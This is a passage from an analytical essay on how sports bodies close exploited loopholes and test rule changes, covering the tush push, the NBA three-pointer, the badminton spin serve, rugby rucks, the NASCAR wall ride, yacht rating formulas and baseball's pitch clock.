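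Interpretivists think that a sport also has principles, namely those that make the best sense of its rules as a whole. J. S. Russell's *Are Rules All an Umpire Has to Work With?* (1999) discusses an 1887 baseball game in which Reddy Mack of Louisville scored and then jostled the opposing catcher so that a teammate could score behind him. The rules forbade a base runner to interfere with a fielder, but Mack was no longer a base runner once he had scored. The umpire disallowed the teammate's run anyway. Russell defends that decision on the principle that officials should interpret rules so as to protect the skills that the game exists to test, which in baseball don't include holding off a catcher.

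Robert Simon developed a similar view in *Internalism and Internal Values in Sport* (2000). The view's main advantage is that people can use it to criticise conventions as well as rules. An interpretivist could condemn the underarm ball even if every cricketer had come to accept it, because it ends the contest between bowler and batter. But people disagree about which skills a sport should test, and they can easily mistake their own preferences for principles.

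In the double-diffuser case, the FIA's Court of Appeal considered a rule's purpose only where its text was unclear. That seems right for officials judging a past race, since the teams relied on the text. A governing body writing next year's rules has more freedom to act on purposes and principles, because teams can read the new text before they compete under it.

### The three-point shot

The NBA's growth in three-point shooting came from the same kind of analysis as the infield shift. In 1979–80, the first season with a three-point line, teams averaged 2.8 three-point attempts a game and made 28% of them. Each attempt was worth an average of 0.84 points, compared with about 0.98 for a two-pointer. By 2024–25, teams attempted 37.6 a game and made 36%, for an average of 1.08 points per attempt, almost the same as the 1.09 for a two-pointer.

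The average for two-pointers includes dunks and layups, which players usually make. A jump shot from just inside the line goes in about 40% of the time, so it is worth 0.8 points on average. A player who steps back behind the line and makes 36% of those shots gains more than a quarter of a point per shot. Teams therefore gave up most of their long two-pointers and kept the shots close to the basket.

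Heavy three-point shooting fails nearly every condition of Wasserman's test. Basketball expects players to shoot. Three-pointers miss more often than other shots, and defenders can guard the line if they leave more space near the basket. The strategy also serves the line's original purpose. The American Basketball Association, a rival league, adopted the three-pointer in 1967 to give smaller players more chance to score and to draw defenders away from the basket. The rule rewards teams for shooting from behind the line, and they do so far more often than anyone expected.

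Formalists have no grounds to object to the three-pointer, and players have long accepted it. An interpretivist could still object that basketball should test a wide range of skills and that three-pointers have crowded some of them out. Commissioner Adam Silver came close to this objection in December 2024, when he said he was less concerned about the number of three-pointers than about teams' offences starting to look alike. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns variety rather than fairness, so a league can take its time addressing it.

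The NBA knows it can influence how many three-pointers teams attempt by moving the line. In 1994 it shortened the line to a uniform 22 feet, and attempts rose from 9.9 to 15.3 per team per game in one season. In 1997 it restored the longer line, and attempts fell from 16.8 to 12.7. Moving the line further back would be awkward, because the court is 50 feet wide and the line in the corners is already only three feet from the sideline. The league would have to widen the court or lose the corner three-pointer. Defenders might also stop guarding weaker shooters at the longer distance and crowd the basket again. So far the league has mostly left teams' reliance on three-pointers alone.

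### The tush push

In American football, a team has four attempts to gain ten yards, and it gets four more if it succeeds. When it needs only a yard, the quarterback can take the ball and dive forward behind his blockers. In the tush push, teammates also push him from behind. The NFL banned pushing a ball carrier for most of its history but dropped the ban in the mid-2000s, and the Eagles began using the play regularly in 2022.

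Reiss and Seifert report that teams gained a first down on 82% of tush pushes from 2022 to 2024. A team that needs one yard on third down can try the play twice. If the two attempts are independent and the first doesn't lose ground, the team gets the first down 97% of the time (1 − 0.18²). A team that trusts the play therefore needs only nine yards from its first two downs.

The Green Bay Packers proposed a ban in February 2025, a month after losing to the Eagles in the playoffs. Their first version would only have stopped players from immediately pushing a teammate who lined up directly behind the snapper (the player who passes the ball back to start the play) and received the ball. Only 16 of the 32 teams supported it, and a rule change needs 24 votes. The owners postponed the decision. In May the Packers proposed a ban on pushing or pulling a runner "in any direction at any time" (*Proposal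 to ban tush push does not pass at Spring League Meeting*). Teams voted 22 to 10 in favor, two votes short of the number needed.

The broader wording looked less like an attack on one team, but NBC Sports' *Tush push remains legal, ban on pushing ball carriers fails* says it was still clearly aimed at the Eagles. The broader wording also raised new objections. Sports Illustrated's *NFL Spring Meetings* reports that some teams didn't want to outlaw the shoves players often give a struggling teammate downfield, and that others thought the rule would be hard to officiate.

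Self-interest explains only some of the votes. The Eagles' owner spent most of a 45-minute debate defending the play. But the Buffalo Bills, the other team that used it often, were not among the ten teams that voted against the ban. Support for a ban is more credible from a team that benefits from the play than from one that has just lost to it.

Supporters of the ban argued mainly from safety, but their evidence was thin. The NFL's data showed no injuries on the play (Maaddi, 2026, *NFL receives no tush push ban proposal this year*). Commissioner Roger Goodell said there were safety concerns that went "beyond data", Front Office Sports reports. He had a point, because the play is so rare that even if nobody gets hurt in 101 attempts, the number in the 2024 season, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3%. But the same reasoning would justify banning almost any unusual play.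 Goodell made a better argument, quoted in WHYY's *NFL postpones a decision on the tush push*, that other kinds of pushing and pulling might be more dangerous, which would support a general ban.

Sean Payton, who coaches the Denver Broncos and sits on the Competition Committee, thought the safety argument was hypocritical. He said the committee had discussed the play's risks for two hours while the league was adding about 1,000 kick returns, which cause concussions. If the NFL ever bans the play, he told reporters, it will "just be like we don't like it, which is OK". An honest objection like that would have been easier to debate, because owners could have asked, as an interpretivist would, whether mass pushing belongs in football. The old ban suggests that earlier rule-makers thought it didn't. But moving opponents by force is a large part of blocking on every play, and the Eagles argued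 that they had succeeded through skill and good design. A conventionalist would have no settled view to appeal to, because the owners were split 22 to 10.

The tush push also does badly on Wasserman's test. It gains a yard or two, and defences can learn to stop it. In 2025 the league's success rate fell to 76.8%. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Eagles succeeded on 21 of 33 attempts (64%) and had stopped using the play in short-yardage situations by the end of the regular season. Other teams did not rush to adopt it, as they should have if it were unanswerable. The league-wide total rose only from 101 to 112, and by Reiss and Seifert's count the Eagles and Bills accounted for 44 of the 112.

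John Lynch, the San Francisco 49ers' general manager and another committee member, suggested in February 2026 that the problem might be "kind of solving itself". The fall in the league's success rate is too small to prove this. With 112 attempts, chance alone would often move an 82% rate by four points, and the rate fell by five. Stricter officiating or weaker Eagles blocking could also have contributed. Still, a league that is unsure whether a strategy is harmful loses little by waiting another year to see whether opponents learn to counter it.

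No team proposed a ban for 2026, and the Packers said they had no plans to try again. The play remained legal that season. In September the NFL was still reminding teams not to line up offside on it (Smith, 2026, *This week's NFL officiating video reminded teams not to line up offside*).

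## Ways of writing the repair

The Green Bay Packers drafted their ban on the tush push twice, and the second wording won more votes but also raised new objections. Any governing body that wants to end an exploit has a similar drafting problem. It can choose from five kinds of repair, and it often combines them:

- **Forbid the act.** This works best when officials can easily see the act and players rarely do it by accident. It fails when teams can get the same advantage from a slightly different act.
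- **Change its cost or reward.** The NBA did this when it raised the penalty for take fouls. It suits acts that are already illegal, or that nobody wants to ban completely, but the governing body has to estimate what the act is worth to a team.
- **Change how officials measure compliance.** The FIA did this when it began testing engines hot. This helps when the limit is sound and the test is too narrow, though teams may then design for the new test.
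- **Give officials a broad clause.** The NBA can now lower a team's lottery odds if it decides that the team has been tanking. Such a clause can cover tactics nobody foresaw, but teams can't be sure what it forbids.
- **Keep something secret or random.** Under the ex post Gold plan, teams wouldn't know the date from which their wins counted. It is hard to exploit a threshold without knowing where it is, but secrecy can also stop competitors from checking how officials applied a rule.

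The right penalty is hard to set because it usually applies to accidental offences as well as deliberate ones. Kendall and Lenten recount that sprinters used to false start on purpose to unsettle their rivals. Until 2003, officials disqualified a runner only for a second false start. From 2003, the first false start brought a warning for the whole field, and officials disqualified any runner who false started after that. A runner could still make the first one deliberately, since the warning applied to everyone. Since January 2010, a single false start has meant disqualification. Kendall and Lenten think this change worked as intended, but it also put Usain Bolt, the favourite, out of the 2011 world championships 100 metres, though he had no reason to false start on purpose.

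A precise limit can have side effects that take years to appear. Some racing yachts move water ballast or a swinging keel to the windward side, which keeps the boat more upright and lets it use more sail. Rule-makers allowed the ballast to tilt the boat by no more than 10 degrees. But a wider hull is harder to tilt, so a wider boat could carry more ballast on one side before reaching the limit. The part of a hull's resistance to tilting that comes from its width grows roughly with the cube of that width, so making a boat 10% wider increases that part by about a third. According to Seahorse's *Walk on the wild side?* (2007), the limit held back water ballast for a while and then led designers to make boats wider and wider.

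### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. A driver can tell in advance whether he is obeying the rule, but the rule lets him pass a school at 50 in thick fog. Under the standard he would have to slow down for the fog, but two police officers may disagree about what speed is reasonable.

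The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more effort to write and standards take more effort to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. Much of what leagues do fits this argument. For example, infielders take up positions before every pitch, and MLB specified where they may stand. It would make less sense to write an exact rule for every unusual move a racing driver might try once.

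Rules take more work to maintain when competitors search for gaps, because someone has to keep amending them. Standards also become more work to enforce, since a team that loses a title because of an official's judgement will dispute it. MLB used both a rule and a standard when it limited defensive shifts and instructed umpires to penalise attempts to get around the purpose of those limits.

### Four urgent repairs

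Four recent exploits became famous almost overnight, and the governing bodies took between four days and five months to repair them.

| Exploit | Famous use | Repair took effect | Delay | Authority used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra defender, college football | 12 October 2024 | 16 October 2024 | 4 days | Interpretation of an existing rule |
| Spin serve, badminton | March 2023 | 12 May 2023 | About 2 months | Temporary change by the federation's council |
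| Wall ride, NASCAR | 30 October 2022 | 31 January 2023 | 3 months | Existing safety clause |
| Refusing to form rucks, rugby | 26 February 2017 | 1 August 2017 | 5 months | Law trial approved by the executive committee |

**The extra defender.** Ohio State trailed Oregon by one point with ten seconds left when Oregon put a 12th defender on the field. The penalty gave Ohio State five yards, but the play used four seconds, according to Football Zebras' *New interpretation closes loophole that allowed Oregon's intentional 12-man defense* (2024). Oregon didn't repeat the foul on the next play, because the game could not end on a defensive penalty and Ohio State would have got another attempt. Ohio State lost 32–31. ABC News' *Oregon exploited a loophole in its win over Ohio State* reports that Oregon's coach, Dan Lanning, said afterwards that his team had worked on the situation, and that officials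 were already preparing a repair.

The NFL had closed the same gap in 2012 by stopping the play before it starts. College football's rules editor, Steve Shaw, instead let the offence recover the lost time. If 12 or more defenders take part in a play after the two-minute timeout in either half, the offence may have the clock reset to its time at the start of the play. The one exception is a defender who is running off the field and does not affect the play (Johnson, 2024, *Football rule interpretation issued for substitution rule*). The offence can still decline the penalty and keep a good result. Under this interpretation, Ohio State would have had its ten seconds back and gained five yards.

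Shaw could act in four days because he was interpreting the rules instead of changing them. His authority was the guiding principle that there should be "no benefit when a team commits a penalty". If referees had to apply that principle directly, they would also have to deal with a defender who drags down a receiver to prevent a certain touchdown, a foul that often benefits the defense. Shaw wrote a narrow rule instead, so teams knew what officials would call the following Saturday.

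In badminton's spin serve, the server flicks the shuttle with a finger while releasing it, then hits it over the net. The spin makes the serve very hard to return. The Danish doubles player Marcus Rindshøj was reportedly the first to use it, at the Polish Open (Free Malaysia Today, *Unreturnable badminton 'spin serve' banned until May 29*, 2023).

The Badminton World Federation (BWF) banned the spin serve two days before a major team championship. It described the ban as an "experimental variation" (BWF, 2023), which its council could adopt without a vote of the members, and the ban was due to expire at the council's next meeting 17 days later. The server now had to "release the shuttle without adding spin". The same clause required the racket to hit the base of the shuttle first, a repair made in the 1980s after Malaysia's Sidek brothers made the shuttle swerve by striking its feathers.

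At that next meeting the council extended the ban until after the 2024 Paralympics, saying it did not want to disturb Olympic qualifying and needed more research on the serve (BWF, 2023). The council extended the ban again in August 2024, and members made it permanent in April 2025 with the wording unchanged (final text in BWF, 2025).

An expiry date is a sensible safeguard for a hurried repair because it forces the governing body to reconsider it. But the ban also removed the best source of evidence, which was top-level matches. Receivers might have learned to return the serve, as NFL defences got better at stopping the tush push, and nobody could find out while the serve was illegal. With the Olympics approaching, the BWF had a good reason to accept that loss of evidence.

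**Refusing to form rucks.** After a tackle in rugby union, players from both teams usually close in over the ball and push against each other, forming a ruck. The ruck creates an offside line that the other defenders must stay behind. Until 2017, a ruck needed at least one player from each team. Against England, Italy's players made their tackles and stayed back, so there was no ruck and no offside line. They could then walk around the tackle and stand among the England players waiting for a pass. England was visibly confused but won 36–15.

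In July 2017 World Rugby, the sport's governing body, announced a new definition of a ruck, which now begins when "at least one player is on their feet and over the ball". The attacking team can therefore create the offside line by itself, so defenders gain nothing by staying away. The change began as a trial in the northern hemisphere on 1 August and in the southern hemisphere the following January.

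World Rugby's work on a new ruck law was already well advanced when Italy's match made the problem famous, so the five months between the match and the new law understate how long the change took. The42 points out that the Chiefs, a New Zealand team, had used the tactic since 2015, and that World Rugby had been trying out different ruck laws since 2016.

A new definition also applies to every tackle, not just those where a team is using the tactic. Australia's rugby union had to ask what the new wording meant, and World Rugby answered in *Clarification 2 2018* (2018). In November 2018 England, the team Italy had used the tactic against, had a late try against New Zealand disallowed because Courtney Lawes was offside when he blocked a kick, and they lost by one point. He would have been onside under the old law, according to sports.legal's *Rugby on the back foot but have the Lawes gone far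 enough* (2019).

**The wall ride.** NASCAR runs the main stock-car championship in the United States. On the last lap at Martinsville in 2022, Ross Chastain needed to gain places to reach the season's four-driver final. He kept his foot on the accelerator and let the outside wall guide his car around the last two turns, passing five cars. The Drive's *NASCAR has banned Ross Chastain's wall-riding Hail Melon move for 2023 season* quotes NASCAR as saying that the move was "within the bounds of the rulebook". NBC Sports' *NASCAR outlaws Ross Chastain Martinsville move* reports that NASCAR did not change the rules for the final, although some competitors had asked it to.

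NASCAR allowed Chastain's move in October, then announced in January that it would penalise any repeat, without changing the rulebook. It cited an existing safety clause covering anything that poses "a dangerous risk" to competitors, officials or spectators, with violations "handled on a case-by-case basis" (NASCAR, 2023). Because the same clause had been in force in October, drivers could learn that the move was now banned only from the announcement, not from the rule's text.

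It was less helpful for moves that only resembled Chastain's. In November 2024 Christopher Bell passed a car on the last lap at Martinsville, slid up into the wall and scraped along it to the finish. The place he gained would have put him in the final. After a 27-minute review, NASCAR ruled the move a safety violation and dropped him from 18th to 22nd, which eliminated him. Bell said he had made a mistake and lost time. His crew chief, Adam Stevens, told NASCAR (2024) that the car was a second slower than on the previous lap, and complained that the team couldn't appeal against a judgement call.

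Elton Sawyer, who runs competition for NASCAR, called the decision straightforward and declined to speculate about Bell's intent, according to Crandall (2024), in *NASCAR explains Bell penalty; still more to review from Martinsville*. Ignoring intent meant officials didn't have to judge it, but drivers then need another way to tell a forbidden wall ride from an ordinary slide into the wall. NASCAR could have written a rule using throttle data, for instance by penalising any driver who stays at full throttle against the wall, but a driver could then have eased off very slightly and ridden the wall anyway.

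### Hulls built to fit a formula

Yacht racing has tried both publishing its rules in full and keeping part of them secret. Boats of different sizes often race together, so organisers give each boat a rating that estimates its speed. In one common method, they multiply the boat's time by its rating to get a corrected time, and the lowest corrected time wins. A boat rated 1.100 that finishes in 10 hours has a corrected time of 11 hours, so it loses to a boat rated 1.000 that finishes in 10 hours 50 minutes. Lowering a boat's rating by 0.001 takes 36 seconds off its corrected time if it finishes in 10 hours.

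A designer can win by making a boat faster or by getting it a rating that is too low for its speed. A change that makes a boat 1% slower but cuts its rating by 2% lowers its corrected time by about 1%.

From around 1970 the leading formula was the published International Offshore Rule (IOR). In S&S Swan Association's *International Offshore Rule* (2024), the naval architects Jim Teeters and Alan Gilbert describe what designers did with it. The formula estimated a boat's length from its girth, the distance around the hull from one edge of the deck to the other. Measurers found the points near the bow and stern where the girth equalled set fractions of the boat's maximum width, and the distance between those points, with small corrections, was the rated length.

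Suppose a hull's girth shrinks steadily from 6 metres in the middle to nothing at each end, 6 metres away. The rated length is the distance between the two places where the girth is half the boat's width. If the boat is 4 metres wide, each place is 4 metres from the middle, so the rated length is 8 metres. A bulge that makes the hull 4.2 metres wide where its width is measured moves both places 10 centimetres inwards. The rated length falls to 7.8 metres, but the boat is as long in the water as before.

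Designers added such bulges, and pinched the stern so that two height measurements made its shape seem steeper and slower than it was. They made the hull as small as possible between the measuring points. Many IOR boats were diamond-shaped from above and hard to control when sailing fast downwind. The formula also made it worthwhile to rely on the crew's weight for stability instead of the hull. A storm during the 1979 Fastnet Race killed 15 sailors, and many of the yachts turned out to have very little ability to right themselves after a large tilt.

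The rule-makers kept patching the formula until it had about 270 variables. For example, they closed the gap that had given a yacht called Cascade a low rating for an unusual arrangement of masts and sails. Later systems instead mapped the whole hull, nowadays with laser scanners, and used the physics of sailing to predict the boat's speed. Designers therefore gain much less from a bulge at one measuring point.

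### A secret formula

In 1984 Britain's Royal Ocean Racing Club (RORC) and its French partner introduced a simpler rating system for club racing, according to RORC Rating Office (2024). It later became IRC, which is now used in many of the world's leading offshore races. An owner submits the boat's measurements and receives a certificate with a single number, but the formula isn't published. Only technical committee members who know its secret parts may change it.

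IRC also relies on broad standards. Seahorse Rating's *IRC2025 Rule* (2025) forbids owners and designers from looking for ways of "artificially reducing the rating of a boat". The rating office may amend any part of the system at any time to prevent "undesirable or unforeseen lines of development", and may refuse a certificate without giving a reason.

James Dadd, then IRC's chief measurer, defended the secrecy in *On the Topic of Transparency* (2016). In his view, designers can exploit the details of published formulas, as when they found that wooden keel parts lowered an IOR rating by more than they slowed the boat. A sailor who can't calculate the effect of such a trick does better to make the boat as fast as possible.

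Designers can still learn about the formula by asking for trial certificates, which give the rating a boat would have with different dimensions. Each yacht is limited to six trials, according to an article published by the Offshore Racing Congress (ORC), which runs a rival system. That is enough to get a starting figure and test five separate changes. But a designer might want to vary ten things, such as weight, draft and the area of each sail, and these form 45 pairs whose effects could interact. According to the article, designers can work out roughly how a little more sail affects the rating of one type of boat, but they can't learn much about designs that differ more from it. Sailmakers learn more because they take part in trials for many boats. The formula also changes every year, so what they learn goes out of date.

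The authorities take leaks seriously. IRC Rating Authority's *Trial Policy* (2023) reported a worrying increase in trials requested by designers. RORC Rating Office's *Copy certificate policy* (2024) limits each buyer to 30 copies of other boats' certificates a year, with no more than five for any one design. The first ten cost £14 each, the next ten £50 and the last ten £100. The total of £1,640 before tax is little for a professional racing team, so the cap on numbers probably does more to prevent leaks than the prices do.

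IRC has nevertheless become more open. Since 2024 it has published the measurements of every boat with a valid certificate, as Scuttlebutt Sailing News' *More transparency for IRC Rule* (2024) reports. Anyone can compare these with the boats' ratings and estimate how much common features raise a rating. This would be much harder for a feature that only two or three boats have, and a new exploit would probably begin with such a feature.

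### Has secrecy stopped the designers?

Designers still shape boats to suit the rating. The yacht designer Julian Everitt notes in *Protecting the herd from the wolves* (2026) that almost every boat built to race under IRC or its predecessor since about 1987 has had a vertical or nearly vertical bow. He blames the system for never finding a fair way to measure a boat's effective length at the front. Teams also choose their equipment with the rating in mind. A boat may hold two certificates, and Sail-World describes one team that used a certificate with fewer sails for a mostly downwind ocean race and won on corrected time.

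The current argument is about scow bows, which are broad and blunt instead of pointed. A boat with one, Palanad 4, won the RORC Transatlantic Race shortly before Everitt wrote. IRC's technical staff had already discussed how to identify and rate such bows, according to *IRC Congress Minutes 2025* (2025). *2026 IRC Rating Formulation Changes* (2026) then raised the ratings of a few designs that have them. The same update also raised ratings for large amounts of water ballast, for interceptors (wedges under the stern that provide lift) and, yet again, for adjustable flaps on some modern keels.

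Designers and rule-makers are therefore still responding to each other, as they did under the IOR, but the resulting boats are different. A scow bow or an interceptor makes a boat faster, and the dispute is over how much its rating should rise. Many IOR bulges made boats slower and helped only because the formula gave those boats a better rating. Dadd hoped for this move away from slow shapes, and secrecy probably helped, since it is risky to build one for a rating benefit that the designer can't calculate. But the yearly updates and the power to refuse a certificate would also discourage slow shapes, and nobody has compared otherwise similar systems with and without a secret formula.

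### The problem of checking

Everitt asks who can judge whether Palanad 4's rating was fair. Rivals can check the boat's measurements but not how the formula uses them. An owner who doubts a rating can ask for a review, but *IRC Rating Queries* (2025) discourages this because reviews take time and often change nothing. The owner will probably have to pay for the review, and the rating may go up. Disputes over how the authorities run the system go to a board that the two organisations behind IRC appoint.

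IRC's administrators say that their software applies the same calculation to everyone and that staff can't adjust the result for one boat. That is a good answer to a suspicion of favouritism, but it doesn't help if the formula contains a mistake. If the formula were published, thousands of designers and owners could check it for errors, though some would exploit an error before reporting it. Secrecy can also be unfair, because it gives an advantage to sailmakers and designers who have built private knowledge from years of trials. ORC publishes everything so that everyone has the same access.

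IRC's administrators could let an independent expert examine the formula in confidence. They could also publish old versions of the formula, but these would reveal a lot about the current one unless it changed substantially every year.

Randomness can give some of the same protection without asking competitors to trust a hidden calculation. In the ex post Gold plan, for example, anyone can check the counting date afterwards. A motor-racing inspector could similarly draw the angle of a load test at random from a published range just before each inspection. Teams would have to build a wing that was stiff at every angle in the range, and could watch both the draw and the test.

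## Trying out new rules and measuring their effects

A governing body can't be sure how teams will respond to a new rule, however carefully the rule is worded. It can try the rule in a lower league first, but Kendall and Lenten point out that trials are hard to arrange and unlikely to reveal every odd case.

Measuring a new rule's effect afterwards is difficult too, because a sport usually has only one top league and nobody can replay a season under the old rule. Leagues also tend to change several rules together, as MLB did in 2023. Teams keep adapting, so a rule may work differently in its fourth year than in its first month.

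Baseball once had something close to a second top league for comparison. In 1973 the American League, one of MLB's two halves, let teams use a designated hitter, who bats in place of the pitcher. The National League didn't adopt the rule permanently until 2022. The American League had higher batting averages, as its administrators had hoped, but its pitchers also hit more batters with the ball. Economists have suggested that pitchers who never bat have less reason to fear being hit in revenge. Part of the difference may also be because designated hitters are more dangerous batters than pitchers, which gives opponents more reason to throw close to them.

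### The pitch clock in the minor leagues

Baseball has no game clock, and for a long time little stopped players from dawdling between pitches. The average nine-inning game in the majors reached a record 3 hours 10 minutes in 2021. A pitch clock counts down the seconds the pitcher has to start his throwing motion. The umpire calls a ball if the pitcher is late and a strike if the batter isn't ready in time.

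MLB introduced a pitch clock partway through the 2021 season in the California League, at one of the lowest levels of the minors. Pitchers had 15 seconds with the bases empty and 17 with runners on. The average game had lasted three hours and two minutes, and it became 21 minutes shorter, according to Baseball America's *MLB Swings For The Fences With Sweeping New Rules Changes*.

In 2022 the pitch clock spread to every full-season minor league, but umpires began enforcing it only after the season had started, which allowed a comparison within one season. The Associated Press's *Minor league game time cut 20 minutes with pitch clocks* compares the first 132 games under the clock with the 335 played before it. Games with the clock were 20 minutes shorter but had almost the same numbers of runs and hits, so the time removed was mostly dead time.

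The year-to-year change was larger. MLB (2022) reported that minor-league games shortened by 26 minutes, from 3:04 in 2021 to 2:38 with the clock in 2022. But major-league games also became six minutes shorter in 2022, without a clock. Associated Press' *Average time of 9-inning game up 2 minutes to 2:38* (2025) credits that drop to PitchCom, a device that lets catchers signal pitches electronically. Subtracting those six minutes leaves an effect of 20 minutes. The correction is rough because the two levels may not have used PitchCom equally, but the result agrees with the other two estimates.

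The majors adopted slightly longer limits than most of the minors had used in 2022, and games became 24 minutes shorter.

| Season | Average nine-inning game | Seconds allowed (bases empty / runners on) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3:10 | No clock |
| 2022 | 3:04 | No clock |
| 2023 | 2:40 | 15 / 20 |
| 2024 | 2:36 | 15 / 18 |
| 2025 | 2:38 | 15 / 18 |

The trial also gave a good idea of how often players would break the rule. Minor-league games were averaging 0.45 violations just before the announcement, and major-league games averaged 0.43 in 2023, for a total of 1,048.

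This trial had several advantages over the Double-A trial of shift limits, which was meant to detect an effect about as small as the normal variation from luck. The clock affected nearly 300 pitches a game, and players wasted time in much the same way at every level. The league wanted to change game length, which it could measure directly, and 20 minutes is far more than game length normally varies from year to year.

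### What players did with the remaining seconds

MLB games gradually got longer during the 2023 season, from an average of 2:37 through April to 2:44 in September. For 2024, MLB cut the pitch clock with runners on base from 20 seconds to 18 over the objections of the players' union, as Associated Press' *Average game time drops 1 minute to 2:36* (2024) reports.

Games have since started getting longer again. The first 421 games of 2026 averaged 2 hours 43 minutes, six minutes more than at the same point in 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *MLB games are taking longer again* (2026). About one of those minutes came from a new system that lets players challenge ball and strike calls. Teams also threw five more pitches a game, and a few had begun calling pitches from the dugout, which takes longer.

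Players have also learned how much time the pitch clock gives them. In 2023 pitchers hurried to avoid violations, but they have let the clock run lower each year, and some now hold the ball to unsettle the batter. Batters, who may call one timeout per plate appearance, called 7.7 a game in the early part of the 2023 season and 16.9 in the same part of the 2026 season.

Meridiano's *Sigue bajando* (2026) reports that violations fell over the same years, from 1,048 in 2023 to 387 in 2026. Together with the longer games, this drop suggests that players had become better at using nearly all of their time without going over. José Caballero of the New York Yankees, for example, regularly waited until the eight-second mark, the last legal moment, to look up at the pitcher. MLB decided this was deceptive.

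The pitch clock has kept most of its initial effect on game length. In May 2023, games were 28 minutes shorter than a year earlier, according to *MLB maintaining trend of quicker games, more steals and hits* (2023). By the spring of 2026, they were about 22 minutes shorter than in the spring of 2022. An estimate based on the clock's first weeks would therefore have overstated its lasting effect by about a quarter.

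The clock's effect on injuries is much less clear. Tony Clark, then head of the players' union, said in 2024 that the clock may have contributed to injuries among pitchers, who have less time to recover between throws. MLB replied, in a statement quoted by Newsday, that arm injuries had risen for decades along with the speed and spin of pitches. That trend is a good reason not to blame the clock for every injury since 2023, but the clock could still have made it worse.

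A one-season trial was unlikely to show whether the pitch clock causes arm injuries, because serious ones are fairly rare and can take years to develop. The clock's staggered introduction could help, because if the clock causes injuries, they should have risen first in the California League, then across the minors and then in the majors. Pitchers moving between levels would blur this pattern, but it would still be better evidence than the majors' injury totals before and after 2023.

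### One rule change in many leagues

Football offers more comparisons than baseball because so many countries play it under the same laws. In 2020, to protect players' welfare during the pandemic, IFAB let each competition decide whether and when to raise its limit on substitutions from three to five per team. Pedro Ricou (2026), in *New rules, old habits*, used this change and others in six more sports to study how 101 leagues responded to their rules.

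Under the old limit of three substitutions, football teams made about 2.85 a match, and every league was close to the limit. But teams in Scotland used all three in 76% of their matches, compared with 95% for teams in Portugal.

When the limit rose from three substitutions to five, the ranking of fourteen top European leagues by number of substitutions stayed almost the same. The rank correlation between the old order and the order in the first season under the new limit was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Correlations between ordinary seasons under the old limit were about as high, ranging from 0.80 to 0.87. Leagues whose teams often did not use their third substitution also tended to make less use of the fourth and fifth.

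The reason is unclear. Pedro Ricou tested whether money, squad rotation, bench quality or player absences explained the order, and none did, but with so few leagues the tests could have detected only a strong link.

The study's main lesson is that evaluating a rule after one season can underestimate its effect. Every league made more substitutions in 2025–26 than in its first season with five allowed, and in most leagues only about three-quarters of the eventual increase came in that first season. The differences between leagues were smaller, but an average would hide them. In 2025–26, the league with the most substitutions averaged about 4.7 per team per match, and the league with the fewest averaged about 4.1.

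The study also checked whether rules in other sports had done what their writers intended:

- In five European ice hockey leagues, playing overtime with three skaters a side multiplied the odds of settling a tied game before a shootout by 1.71. If half of tied games had been settled that way before, 63% would be afterwards.
- In basketball outside the NBA, moving the three-point line further out in 2010 reduced the share of shots taken from behind it by about 9.9% of that share. A league that took 35% of its shots from there would drop to about 31.5%, not to 25%.
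- Pitch clocks shortened games in all four baseball leagues tested.

The effects of the three-point line and the clocks varied in size between leagues. Pedro Ricou wrongly predicted that the first pitch clocks would have a constant effect per second of clock. A trial in one league can therefore show the direction of an effect elsewhere more reliably than its size.

The evidence that leagues keep their order is weaker outside football. Only four of eight tests passed, but each covered four to eight leagues. With so few leagues, about half the tests would fail even if the true correlation were always 0.7, so the result is weak evidence either way.

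The football results also have limits, because the 0.89 figure comes from an analysis done after the fact. A better test used twelve second divisions, with the prediction written down before anyone had read their records, and gave a correlation of 0.73. But second divisions tend to resemble the top league in their own country, so the twelve cases are not fully independent. The predictions were also stored in a private archive whose history was later rewritten, which makes their dates harder to check than entries in a public register.

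The pandemic could have increased substitutions by itself, since teams played more matches in less time. England kept the limit of three in 2020–21, and its teams made no more substitutions than before. This is only weak evidence against a pandemic effect, because teams already close to the limit couldn't make many more substitutions even if they wanted to.

### Three points for a win

Most football leagues used to give two points for a win and one for a draw. England began giving three points for a win in 1981, and most leagues elsewhere had followed by the mid-1990s. Administrators hoped that teams would attack more instead of settling for draws.

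Suppose the score is level near the end of a match, and attacking gives a team a chance *w* of scoring the winner and a chance *l* of conceding it. Under the old system, a win earned one point more than a draw and a loss earned one point less, so attacking was worthwhile when *w* > *l*. With three points for a win, a win earns two points more than a draw and a loss still earns only one less, so attacking is worthwhile when 2*w* > *l*. A team should now attack even if it is somewhat more likely to concede than to score.

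But the extra point has the opposite effect on a team that is already ahead. If it concedes an equaliser, it now loses two points instead of one, so it has twice as much reason to defend, waste time or foul. Whether the rule produces more attacking play overall depends on how long teams are level during a match and how well they can protect a lead.

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, 2005) studied Spain, which adopted three points for a win in 1995. It used difference-in-differences to compare the change in league matches with the change in Spanish cup matches. The cup has many of the same teams and referees, but it is a knockout competition, so it doesn't award points for wins.

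League teams did attack more, but they also committed more fouls, which the paper treats as sabotage, meaning effort to make an opponent play worse. Teams that took the lead became more defensive. Overall, teams scored no more goals than before, although the rule would have looked like a success if the league had measured only shots.

*Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (Moschini, 2010) reached a more favourable conclusion. It used about 30 years of results from 35 countries and found that the three-point system led to more goals and fewer draws. Pedro Ricou, citing Moschini, notes that the effect seems to differ between countries, so both findings could be right.

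The two designs also have different weaknesses. The Spanish comparison removes the effect of anything that changed in both competitions, but it covers only one country, and knockout matches differ somewhat from league matches. Moschini's study covers 35 countries, so the peculiarities of one league matter less. But football was also changing in other ways. In 1992, for example, IFAB stopped goalkeepers from handling deliberate back-passes, so a simple count of goals before and after the mid-1990s would mix the effects of the two rules. Countries adopted three points for a win in different years, which helps to separate those effects. Moschini's broader evidence deserves more weight on goals and draws, while the Spanish study is better evidence about fouls, which final scores don't record.

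Administrators can also reward attacking more directly by offering a bonus that teams can earn only by scoring. Rewarding wins is less direct because a football team can protect a win by fouling. Kendall and Lenten describe a study of Super Rugby, a southern-hemisphere competition that gives bonus points for certain scoring outcomes. The study examined the last eight minutes of matches and found that the bonus changed how teams played, as administrators had wanted.

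### Planning the evaluation before the change

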